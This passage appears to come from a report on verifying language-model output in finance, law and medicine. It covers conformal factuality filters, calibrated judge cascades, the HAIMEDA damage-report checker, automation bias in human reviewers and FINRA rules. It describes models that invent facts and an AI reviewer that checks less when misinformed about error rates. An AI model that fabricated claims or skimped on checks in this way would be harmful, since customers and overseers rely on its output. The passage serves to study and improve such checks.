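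For each calibration answer, the firm finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If the filter keeps claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim:

| Calibration answer | Scores of its false claims | Lowest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.35 and 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | none | 0 |

The firm sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration answers and α is the share of filtered answers allowed to contain a false claim. With 99 answers and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the firm takes the 90th threshold. If that threshold is 0.80, the filter from then on deletes every claim that scores 0.80 or less.

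The guarantee assumes that a new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. If someone labeled the new answer, it would have its own lowest safe threshold, making 100 in total. Because nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no higher than the firm's threshold, and the filter removes every false claim in the answer.

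Statisticians call this symmetry exchangeability. The proof assumes only this, so the guarantee holds for any model and any score. It would hold even for random scores, but the threshold would then have to be so high that little text would remain.

The 90% is a share of answers, not of claims, and it is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. If a firm labels 99 answers once and keeps the threshold, its true success rate will be around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could be 85% by bad luck. With 999 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. The size of the set also limits how strict the target can be. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 answers, because with fewer the formula selects a position past the end of the list and the filter has to delete everything.

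### Five claims about a savings account

A customer asks an invented bank whether she can take money out of her fixed-term savings account early. The model's answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Score | True? | At a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account pays 4% interest a year | 0.97 | Yes | Kept |
| The term is two years | 0.93 | Yes | Kept |
| You can withdraw money early | 0.88 | Yes | Kept |
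| An early withdrawal costs 90 days' interest | 0.71 | Yes | Deleted |
| The bank pays out interest every month | 0.55 | No | Deleted |

The filter removed the false claim, so this answer counts as a success under the guarantee. But the filter also removed the mention of the penalty, so the customer could reasonably conclude that she can withdraw her money for free.

In the last step, a language model merges the remaining claims into prose. The proof assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto instruct GPT-4 to use only the facts it receives, but the result can still read oddly. In one of their examples, the filtered biography of an Indian high jumper no longer mentions that he had polio but still says he pursued his passion for sports "despite his condition".

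### The first results, from GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google, and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers. They then split each set in half 1,000 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The average share of fully correct answers closely matched the target. With the frequency score, filtering had roughly these effects:

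| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Google questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

These are good results for GPT-4, which invented many details about little-known people. Most biographies lost about half their claims and were still informative. A few lost all of them, and for one Colombian athlete the output was only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

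### Empty answers count as correct

An empty answer contains no false claim, so a filter can meet any target by deleting everything. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often this happens when a model writes its answer after up to three rounds of searching. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Google questions:

| Target | Answers with any text left | Of these, fully supported |
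|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

Raising the target from 80% to 95% removed every claim from most of the answers that still had any, and made the rest hardly any more reliable. The method still met its target, because 96.4% of all answers contained no unsupported claim. Like Amazon's soundness, this figure includes answers that nobody received. The last column, which matters to a customer, may be too high because it averages the rates from 100 random splits of the data. Pooling the answers from all splits gives about 63% at the 95% target.

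The other five combinations of model and dataset did better, with 78–95% of the remaining answers fully supported at the 95% target. In a later paper, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), Rehman and Yeh tested GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B as agents that decide when to search again. At the 95% target, 17–60% of answers had any text left after filtering, and 89–96% of those were fully supported. Before filtering, only about 65% of answers to Google questions were fully supported, so here the filter clearly helped the people who got an answer.

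Both studies calibrated on only 30 answers. For a 95% target, the formula then picks the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one false claim with an unusually high score can cause every claim to be removed from most new answers. The score was also weak because it measures how close a claim is in meaning to the retrieved passages, and "the fee is 4%" is very close to "the fee is 5%".

A better score would keep more text at the same target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, trained a combination of four scores on medical questions, which raised the share of claims kept at a 90% target from 24% to 39%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small classifiers similar to MiniCheck scored claims at least as well as large general models, with less than a hundredth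 of the computation. But at high targets, the filter deleted many true claims whichever score they used.

Cherian and colleagues also tried keeping about 70% of the claims and calculating how likely the remaining text is to be free of errors, instead of fixing that probability in advance. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. A 63% chance of being right is too low for a bank to send a letter to a customer, but the bank could use the number to decide which letters a person reads first.

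### A good average can hide a bad topic

Suppose 80% of the bank's questions are about savings and 20% about mortgages. If 97% of the filtered savings answers are free of errors but only 62% of the mortgage answers are, the average is 90%. The guarantee holds, even though 38% of the mortgage answers contain a false claim.

Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in more than 8,000 biographies written by GPT-3.5. The original method did worse on people whose Wikipedia pages had few visitors, presumably because the model knew less about them. The filter in this test could leave up to three false claims, because the scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee that no false claims remained.

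The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each topic, but the bank would then need 99 labelled answers about mortgages and another 99 about savings. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a threshold that varies with the features of the question, which also works for overlapping groups. Their method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, and its error rate stayed close to the target for both. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also offers guarantees by group.

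Someone still has to name the groups in advance. Without strong assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90% for every individual question, so answers about mortgages for self-employed people could be worse than mortgage answers in general.

### New laws and new products

The symmetry argument fails when new questions differ from the old ones, or when the right answers change. If the bank raises the withdrawal penalty from 90 to 180 days' interest but the model still relies on the old terms, it will output "90 days" every time. The false claim then gets the highest possible frequency score and passes the filter. The old calibration set doesn't reveal the problem, because the claim was true when people labelled it.

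The guarantee weakens only slightly when new cases differ slightly from old ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper about a different use of the technique, proves that the guarantee loses at most ρ if no event's probability differs by more than ρ between old and new cases. If one question in 20 is about a new product and nothing else has changed, a 90% guarantee becomes at least 85%, but the bound is useless if a new law affects every answer.

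Experiments show that large changes break the guarantee. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. A firm that switches to a new model should therefore expect to label a new calibration set. Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough similar errors to the calibration set raised that share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

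*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied a related method that releases or withholds whole outputs. Thresholds moved from one dataset to another missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not help, although it worked well when conditions changed gradually. A monitor that tracked errors and withdrew the guarantee when there were too many certified none of the 16 cases, and still released most outputs where the target was achievable. But the monitor needs a label saying whether each output was right, including the ones it withheld, so in practice a firm would have to run it on a random sample that people label.

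Another reply is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new question, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does. One of its authors did most of the work during an internship at the reinsurer Munich Re, so the industry is apparently interested. Weighting cannot help with questions about a new law if no calibration example resembles them.

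No published study appears to have tested conformal factuality on legal or financial text. This is a serious gap because rules and figures change often in both fields, and a small change in wording can reverse a claim. *FinGround* (2026) suggests how a filter might score financial claims. It sorts them into six types, such as numerical, temporal and regulatory, and checks each differently, for example by redoing the arithmetic.

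### Errors in the labels

The guarantee is about truth as recorded in the labels, which may contain errors. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates model judges that can abstain, tested the effect of random errors by flipping up to 20% of its calibration labels. The judges became more cautious and stayed within their error limit, but at 20% many of them abstained almost every time. They probably became more cautious because most confident verdicts are right, so a random flip usually makes a correct verdict look wrong.

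Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the grader and the scoring program both wrongly treat the bank as paying interest every month, that claim gets a high score and the label "true", and the filter will keep letting it through. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and label the claims, so the real error rates may be higher than the ones they report. In Cherian and colleagues' medical test, GPT-3.5 also graded its own claims, but it compared them with reference answers.

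Automated graders can disagree even on simple financial answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used questions about company filings with a single number as the right answer. A model judge agreed with the grading program on 90% of the answers the program had marked right and 93% of those it had marked wrong. Prose is harder to grade than a number, so a bank that uses a model to label its calibration set should have people check a sample of the labels.

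With legal text, it is also harder to decide which statements to label. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes counting a statement about a deadline if it gives a date or says what starts the clock, but usually not if it only says that deadlines vary and the reader should check local rules. This is a sensible way to count errors, but a firm that filters legal answers would also have to make sure the filter never deletes such a warning.

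### When the deleted claim was a warning

The answer the bank's customer received was misleading, even though all three of its claims were true. No threshold can prevent this, because the guarantee covers only the claims that remain. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples has the same fault. When prompted about "John Estes", GPT-4 listed several people with that name and wrote that it needed more information. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist, so someone who wanted to know about the American football player would find no mention of him.

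One fix is to keep a permission and its conditions together when splitting the answer. The filter would then have to keep or delete "You can withdraw early, but it costs 90 days' interest" as a single claim. Longer claims are more likely to contain an error, so the filter would probably delete more text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a similar method for chains of reasoning, which keeps a step only together with the steps it depends on. A bank could link each permission to its conditions in the same way.

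*CARE* (2026), a system for medical summaries, has one calibrated control for hallucinations and another for omissions. The second requires labels for what a summary must contain, as well as for what is false. A bank could list what answers to common questions must contain, starting with penalties and deadlines, and send an answer to an employee whenever the filter deletes a listed item.

### Judges that answer only when confident

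A firm can avoid misleading deletions by releasing or withholding whole answers. The guarantee can then apply to the answers that customers receive: at most a share α of the released answers is wrong. Kotte gives the least that any check must withhold to achieve this. If a share μ of the drafts is wrong, and μ is larger than α, the minimum is

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose 250 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the firm allows 5% errors among those it releases. By the formula, it must withhold at least 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%, of the drafts. A perfect check would withhold 211 wrong drafts and release 789, of which 39 would be wrong. A real check also withholds correct drafts, so it has to withhold more in total. The firm can calculate this minimum from a labelled sample before it builds anything, and a high result means it needs a better model more than a better check.

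*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the same idea to model judges. Each judge predicts which of two texts people would prefer and gives a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the prediction is accepted. Otherwise, a stronger and more expensive model judges the pair. If the strongest model's score is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

To set a judge's threshold, they start near 1 and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the verdicts above the threshold disagree with people's, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate, much as the rule of three does when there are no errors. They stop before the limit exceeds the target. Here is an invented example with a target of 10% and a 90% confidence level:

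| Threshold | Verdicts above it | Wrong | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | about 7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | about 9% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 21 | about 11% |

The firm would choose a threshold of 0.90, even though only 8.4% of the verdicts above 0.85 were wrong. This margin makes the guarantee stronger than that of conformal factuality, because it holds with 90% probability for the calibration set the firm has, not just on average over all the sets it might have had.

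Models' confidence scores also tend to overstate how often people will agree with their verdicts. To correct this, Jung and colleagues showed each judge model examples of verdicts by different people, had it imitate up to five of those people, and used the agreement among the imitations as its confidence score. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy.

On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of these verdicts. When the researchers instead accepted every verdict to which GPT-4 assigned a probability above 85%, it judged 95% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of the splits. The cascade also met its targets in more than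 90% of the splits when the calibration and test conversations came from different chatbots, though this is a milder change than a new law because the judges' task stayed the same.

The models are old, but the procedure works with any judge model. To use it as an output check, a firm would replace the question about preferences with "Does this source support this claim?" and calibrate on the approvals, since it releases the approved claims. A small model could then approve the easy claims, a large one check the doubtful ones, and a lawyer or adviser read the rest. The number of claims that should go to a person depends on what a deferral costs, as it did for the tax returns. The calibration labels have to come from people who can recognise a wrong answer. If two lawyers often disagree about whether a case supports an argument, no judge model can reliably agree with both, and the procedure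 will send most of those claims to a person.

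## Expert damage reports in Germany and the human sign-off

Most of the checks described so far send the cases they cannot resolve to a person. For German damage reports on medical devices, a person approves everything, because each report carries an expert's signature. After a device breaks, an insurer, court or public authority may ask a sworn expert witness what happened, and the report can determine who pays.

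HAIMEDA (Hybrid AI for Medical Device Assessment) drafts these reports. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describe how they built and tested it with one such expert. He owes confidentiality to patients, device operators and insurers, and his contracts also rule out sending case files to an outside service. The whole system therefore runs on one PC with a consumer graphics card. It uses a small language model, a German version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the developers trained further on 899 past reports.

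### From the inputs to the signature

The expert inspects the device and enters the findings. Before the model writes a chapter, a program tests whether it has enough to work with. In the paper's example, a description of the damage requires one of two sets of inputs:

- the device type, serial number and device category, or
- the device category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

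The program uses a tableau, a method from logic that splits a rule into branches. Conditions joined by "and" stay on the same branch, while each "or" opens a new one. The rule holds if the inputs meet every condition on at least one branch. If the serial number is missing, the first branch fails, but the second can still succeed. The program blocks the draft only if both fail. If the inputs contain a safety-critical term, another rule requires them to also state how the device failed and its regulatory risk category. For smaller gaps, the program warns the expert but lets them continue.

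This gate is useful because a model that has to describe a device without any details may well invent them. But the gate mostly tests whether information is present, not whether it is true. If the expert mistypes the serial number, the wrong number passes the gate and every later check, because the later checks compare the draft with the inputs.

The model then writes the chapter in about 14 seconds, according to *Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch, 2025), the master's thesis behind the system. Next, a program extracts dates, numbers, identifiers, phrases and whole statements from both the inputs and the draft, and compares the two sets. Items found only in the draft may be inventions, and items found only in the inputs may be omissions.

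The program compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, ignoring only differences in formatting. In the paper's example, the inputs contain the identifier BF-1HTJO and the date 2024-11-03. The program accepts the draft's 03.11.2024 because it is the same date in German notation. It flags the draft's identifier, which ends in a zero instead of the letter O, an error a person could easily overlook.

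Exact matching, like searching a company's accounts for the right digits, can miss a correct value used in the wrong place. If the inputs contain both the date of purchase and the date of the damage, exact matching won't flag a draft that swaps them, because both dates appear in the inputs.

Free text needs a looser comparison, because the draft is supposed to rephrase the expert's notes. The program scores each pair of statements in five ways, including shared words, shared keywords and similarity of meaning as measured by an embedding model. It then combines the five scores into one number and measures how well the scores agree with each other. By default, two statements match if the combined score is above 45% and the agreement is above 40%, subject to some further conditions.

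Suppose the expert noted that liquid entered through a worn seal, and the draft says it entered through an open cover. The sentences share most of their words and are close in meaning, but the first suggests wear and the second suggests operator error.

The system shows the expert the discrepancies it finds, and he corrects the text and signs the report. In the 2025 version, he had to copy the finished text into another program by hand, so the checks did not cover any changes he made there.

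### What each check caught

Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component in 100 runs. The test material included correct statements from real reports, versions with false values or invented statements, and versions with important information removed.

| What the program checks | Method | False content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | not applicable | 100% |
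| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Exact matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The 100% means that the gate found every missing input that its rules required, but the rules may not require everything a good report needs.

Exact matching missed 17% of the false values because the program has to find a value in the text before it can compare it. It recognises dates and identifiers by their patterns, so it may overlook a serial number if the manufacturer uses an unusual format. Sigloch expects that better patterns could bring the detection rate close to 100%. The rate for false statements is unlikely to get that high, because checking them requires judging their meaning.

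The logical rules and exact matching take less than 20 milliseconds, while comparing the statements takes 16.6 seconds per chapter. That is longer than the model takes to write the chapter, but it hardly matters for a report that takes hours. The expert complained, though, that corrections sometimes took a long time. He rated the checking of dates, identifiers and numbers 4.5 out of 5 and the checking of statements 2.5.

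The most important missing figure is the false alarm rate. The tests included correct statements, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many of them the program flagged. If a chapter has 50 statements, one of them false, and the program wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, the expert has to dismiss about five false alarms. At 30%, he has to dismiss about 15 and may stop reading them carefully. The thesis says that testing confirmed the default threshold as the best balance between false alarms and misses, but the later paper says that the researchers did not systematically compare all five settings.

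HAIMEDA also summarises its comparisons in a coverage score, in which a date or identifier counts two and a half times as much as a statement. The weights reflect how reliable each comparison is, not how much an error matters. A false statement about the cause of the damage could therefore decide who is liable, yet lower the score less than a wrong date would.

### Why omissions are hard to find

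The program can compare a false statement in the draft with the inputs, but an omission leaves it no sentence to compare. It has to infer the omission from low similarity scores between the expert's note and each sentence in the draft. A related sentence can hide the gap. For example, if the note says "The operator had reported the worn seal in March" and the draft says only "The seal showed wear", the two may be similar enough for the program to treat the note as covered, even though the draft doesn't mention the operator's warning.

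The program found missing dates, identifiers and phrases more often than false ones, although omissions were harder to find in some other parts of the test. It can look for each extracted input in the draft, which is much easier when the input is a serial number than when it is a statement that the draft may have reworded.

Experiments with model judges suggest such a list is important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and counted how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the clean one. Guessing would be right half the time. Across eight designs, the judges were right for 79–94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but only 50–63% of those with omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote did not help much.

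It did help to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another did the same work in a single request, catching 36.9% and wrongly flagging 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and failed when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. HAIMEDA's much higher 65% is not comparable with these figures because it comes without a false alarm rate.

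The pattern also appears outside medicine. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. Together, the reviewers found 93, and all seven they missed were omissions.

Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can find an omission in an AI draft only by redoing the work. This is too strong for facts already in the file, since a program can list those facts and check the draft for them. But it holds for information that never got into the file. If the expert forgot to ask whether the hospital had serviced the device, HAIMEDA can't detect the omission unless one of its rules requires that information.

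### Six timed reports

The expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it, on cases of similar scope. Sigloch's thesis gives these times per report:

| Task | Without HAIMEDA | With HAIMEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Research in documents | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Final review | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours |

The total fell by 30%. It excludes inspections and phone calls, which the system does not affect, and 2.25 hours of initial training.

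Six reports by one person are too few to show much. There are 20 ways to divide six reports into two groups of three, so even if HAIMEDA made no difference, its group would contain the three fastest reports one time in 20 by chance. Sigloch and Benzmüller give only averages, so we can't tell whether the three reports written with HAIMEDA were the fastest. The expert had also helped to define the system's requirements and test its prototypes, and he knew which reports it had drafted. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that the trial gives only "directional evidence".

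The trial also didn't compare the number of errors in the finished reports. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) explains why time savings mean little without that comparison. In its example, two analysts receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, approves it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive if only time is measured, but the errors are still in the brief for someone else to find.

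Lijo suggests calculating how much extra work an error would have to cause to cancel the time saved. HAIMEDA saved 180 minutes per report. If it also led to one additional faulty report in every ten, the break-even point would be 180 / 0.1, or 1,800 minutes of extra work per faulty report. The system would then be worth using only if a faulty report caused less than 30 hours of extra work, and a wrong opinion in a lawsuit could easily cause more.

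### How often reviewers catch errors

The expert's review is the last safeguard. If the program misses 28% of the false statements and the expert catches half of those, 14% of the false statements remain in the signed report. The real figure could be higher because a false statement that closely resembles a true one is hard for both to catch, and the expert may read unflagged text less carefully. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test for this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. They rely on the displayed discrepancies and the mandatory sign-off to limit it, but leave open whether these are enough.

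The evidence from medicine is worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
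|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Unlike a mammogram reader, HAIMEDA's expert has inspected the device himself and entered the findings, so he may notice a false detail from memory. A lawyer who signs a colleague's AI-assisted brief, as in some of the sanctions cases, doesn't have that advantage.

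Reviewers also miss errors when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against a defendant. It found that the court should have rejected 4% of these claims outright and reduced the amount in another 10%. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, and a case file averages 55 pages, so their sign-off is weak evidence that they read the file carefully.

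Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement and recommends an answer, with links to the quotations and tables it relies on. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching, where students made up to 62% fewer errors. This is good evidence that AI can improve a human review, although the participants were students and had more time than the court's staff. We also can't tell from an average gain how often they accepted a wrong recommendation.

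The kind of help a reviewer gets seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations of a model's answer can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, while evidence they can check makes them less likely to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias, and that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. A fluent paragraph on why a seal failed could therefore make the expert's review worse. Showing the expert's own note beside each statement, then listing any notes that match no statement, would probably help more.

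A reviewer can't tell from a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" how much to check. Lijo tested more specific warnings on an AI reviewer that checked the figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but tended to check either everything or nothing. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went through with a wrong figure instead of none. People may behave differently, but a firm that tells its staff a tool is "99% accurate" should expect them to check less.

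Williams proposes measures for reviewers that amount to recall and the false approval rate, so a firm can test its reviewers as it tests any other output check. It could plant known errors, including omissions, in some drafts and correct any that remain before release. It would then know how much the sign-off adds to the automatic checks.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

AI may not save much time if people have to check everything carefully. Yuvaraj (2025) makes this argument about legal practice in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. Language models have no direct connection to the facts, and lawyers can't see how the models reach an answer. Because lawyers have duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, any gain in efficiency creates a correspondingly greater need to verify, and the net value of AI to them is often negligible. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*,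 Yuvaraj thinks automated checks don't solve the problem, because they may have the same faults as the model.

The main reply is that the balance depends on the task. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI for particular parts of a file. A tool that is useless for legal research may still save time elsewhere. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts more of the argument but also distinguishes low-stakes tasks that need little checking from core legal work that needs a lot.

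HAIMEDA's trial fits the reply better than the paradox. Writing and research took four hours less and the final review took one hour more, so the extra review offset a quarter of the time saved. But if the expert missed errors that he would not have made himself, an adequate review would have taken longer.

Doctors' messages to patients come closer to Yuvaraj's prediction, because short messages take little time to write even without AI. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, but that the effort of reviewing them may offset this. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, even though 80% of messages received no reply. Dartmouth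 researchers reduced editing by 26% by adapting drafts to each doctor's writing style, according to the college's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

Lijo's mathematical model of checking shows where the paradox should hold. It assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking has a constant chance per minute of finding an error, if there is one. Let κ be the average time needed to find it, q the share of drafts with an error, R the time needed to repair an error and c the time it costs if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above

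q† = κ / (c − R)

and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q / q†). Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. The threshold q† is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of the drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If only 1% do, less than a minute is enough.

In this model, a more accurate AI needs less checking, which contradicts the strong version of Yuvaraj's claim. But the share of faulty drafts that get through stays at 0.85% in both cases, because the reviewer uses the improvement to save time. To reduce that share, a firm has to make errors easier to find, for instance by putting the source next to each claim. When a missed error would have extremely serious consequences, the threshold is so low that checking remains worthwhile even with a very good model.

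The formula also requires the firm to know q. Williams finds that lawyers mostly don't have such figures for their tools. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers verify less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Without error rates for the task at hand, they have no such basis and must check everything. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the firm in Lijo's example would need 352 drafts of the same kind in a row without an error before it could stop checking. At two hours per review, HAIMEDA's expert would need about 700 hours to check that many reports.

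## Investor communications at US brokers and the release workflow

The German expert signs every report before anyone relies on it. US brokers need sign-off before sending some messages but may review others afterwards, depending mainly on who receives them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates brokers under SEC oversight, sets these duties in two rules. *2210. Communications with the Public* covers what brokers may write and who must approve it, and *3110. Supervision* covers how they review their employees' work.

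### Who approves a message, and when

Rule 2210 divides written messages into three types:

| Type | Recipients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A registered principal approves it before use |
| Correspondence | At most 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal reviews it under the firm's procedures, which may allow review after sending |
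| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors | A principal reviews it under the firm's procedures, which may allow review after sending |

If an adviser emails a paragraph about a fund to 20 retail investors (anyone who doesn't count as an institution), it is correspondence. If a colleague sends the same paragraph to six other retail investors that month, it has reached 26 people and probably needed approval from a registered principal, a manager who has qualified to supervise a broker's business. A release system therefore has to count recipients across the whole firm.

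Some retail communications don't need approval in advance, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services, such as general commentary on the day's markets. A broker can also reuse a communication without advance approval if another broker has filed it with FINRA and FINRA has found it consistent with its standards, as long as the broker reusing it makes no material changes. A broker could lose this exception by having a language model rewrite the communication.

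A firm that reviews correspondence after sending it must train its employees, document the training and check that they follow the procedures. The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. Under Rule 3110, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Supervisors may delegate parts of the review but remain responsible for it. Except at firms too small to avoid it, supervisors may not supervise their own activities, so the employee who prompts the model should not also approve the draft.

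### What "fair and balanced" requires

The general content standards apply to all three types of message. Suppose an invented broker wants to describe the equally invented Alder Bond Fund on its website, and a language model drafts this:

"The Alder Bond Fund returned 6.2% over the past year with low risk, costs just 0.45% a year, and should return about 5% next year."

Both reported figures appear in the fund's documents, but the sentence breaks FINRA's rules in several ways:

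- The firm may not show only the past year's return. It must also give the standardised returns that SEC rules require, which cover one, five and ten years, and the maximum sales charge if there is one.
- The fund company is temporarily waiving part of its fee. The 0.45% is the cost after this waiver, and the firm must also show the cost before it, which is 0.70%.
- "Low risk" is unbalanced, because bond funds lose value when interest rates rise. A firm may not leave out a material fact if the omission makes the message misleading.
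- The 5% is a projection, which Rule 2210 has long banned with a few exceptions.

A link to the prospectus would not solve these problems. FINRA lets brokers link to further explanation, but the message has to be fair and balanced without it. Fees and standardised returns must be prominent, and a firm may put information in a footnote only if that doesn't make the message harder to understand. Checking the text alone would not reveal whether the website shows the 0.70% in tiny grey type.

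### Generated text and chatbots

FINRA applies the same standards to text from a language model. In May 2024, it confirmed that a broker is as responsible for a message from an AI tool as for one from an employee. A chatbot message can be any of the three types, depending on its content and who receives it.

FINRA's communication categories are hard to apply to a live chat. An answer to one customer looks like correspondence, which the firm can review after sending it. But if the chatbot gives 26 customers nearly the same description of the Alder fund within a month, the description may be a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before the first customer read it. FINRA hasn't explained in its published answers how similar two messages must be to count as one. A cautious broker could let the chatbot choose among approved fund descriptions and write freely only when it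 isn't promoting or recommending anything.

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025), suggests that firms test a model's accuracy, store prompts and outputs, track which version they used and when, and have people check the outputs. Firms must, however, keep the messages themselves. The report also criticises firms that reviewed electronic messages without adequate samples or targeted keyword searches.

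Brokers used software to screen messages long before they used language models. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) reports that FINRA accepted keyword screening of emails but held each supervisor responsible for flaws in the criteria. The same principle would make a supervisor responsible for a model judge that approves too much.

In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* proposed to drop the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures for deciding which communications need prior approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the author's qualifications, the use of performance data and the firm's past problems. The content standards would stay the same. FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change. The comment period ended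 on September 11, and principals must still approve retail communications before use unless a new rule takes effect.

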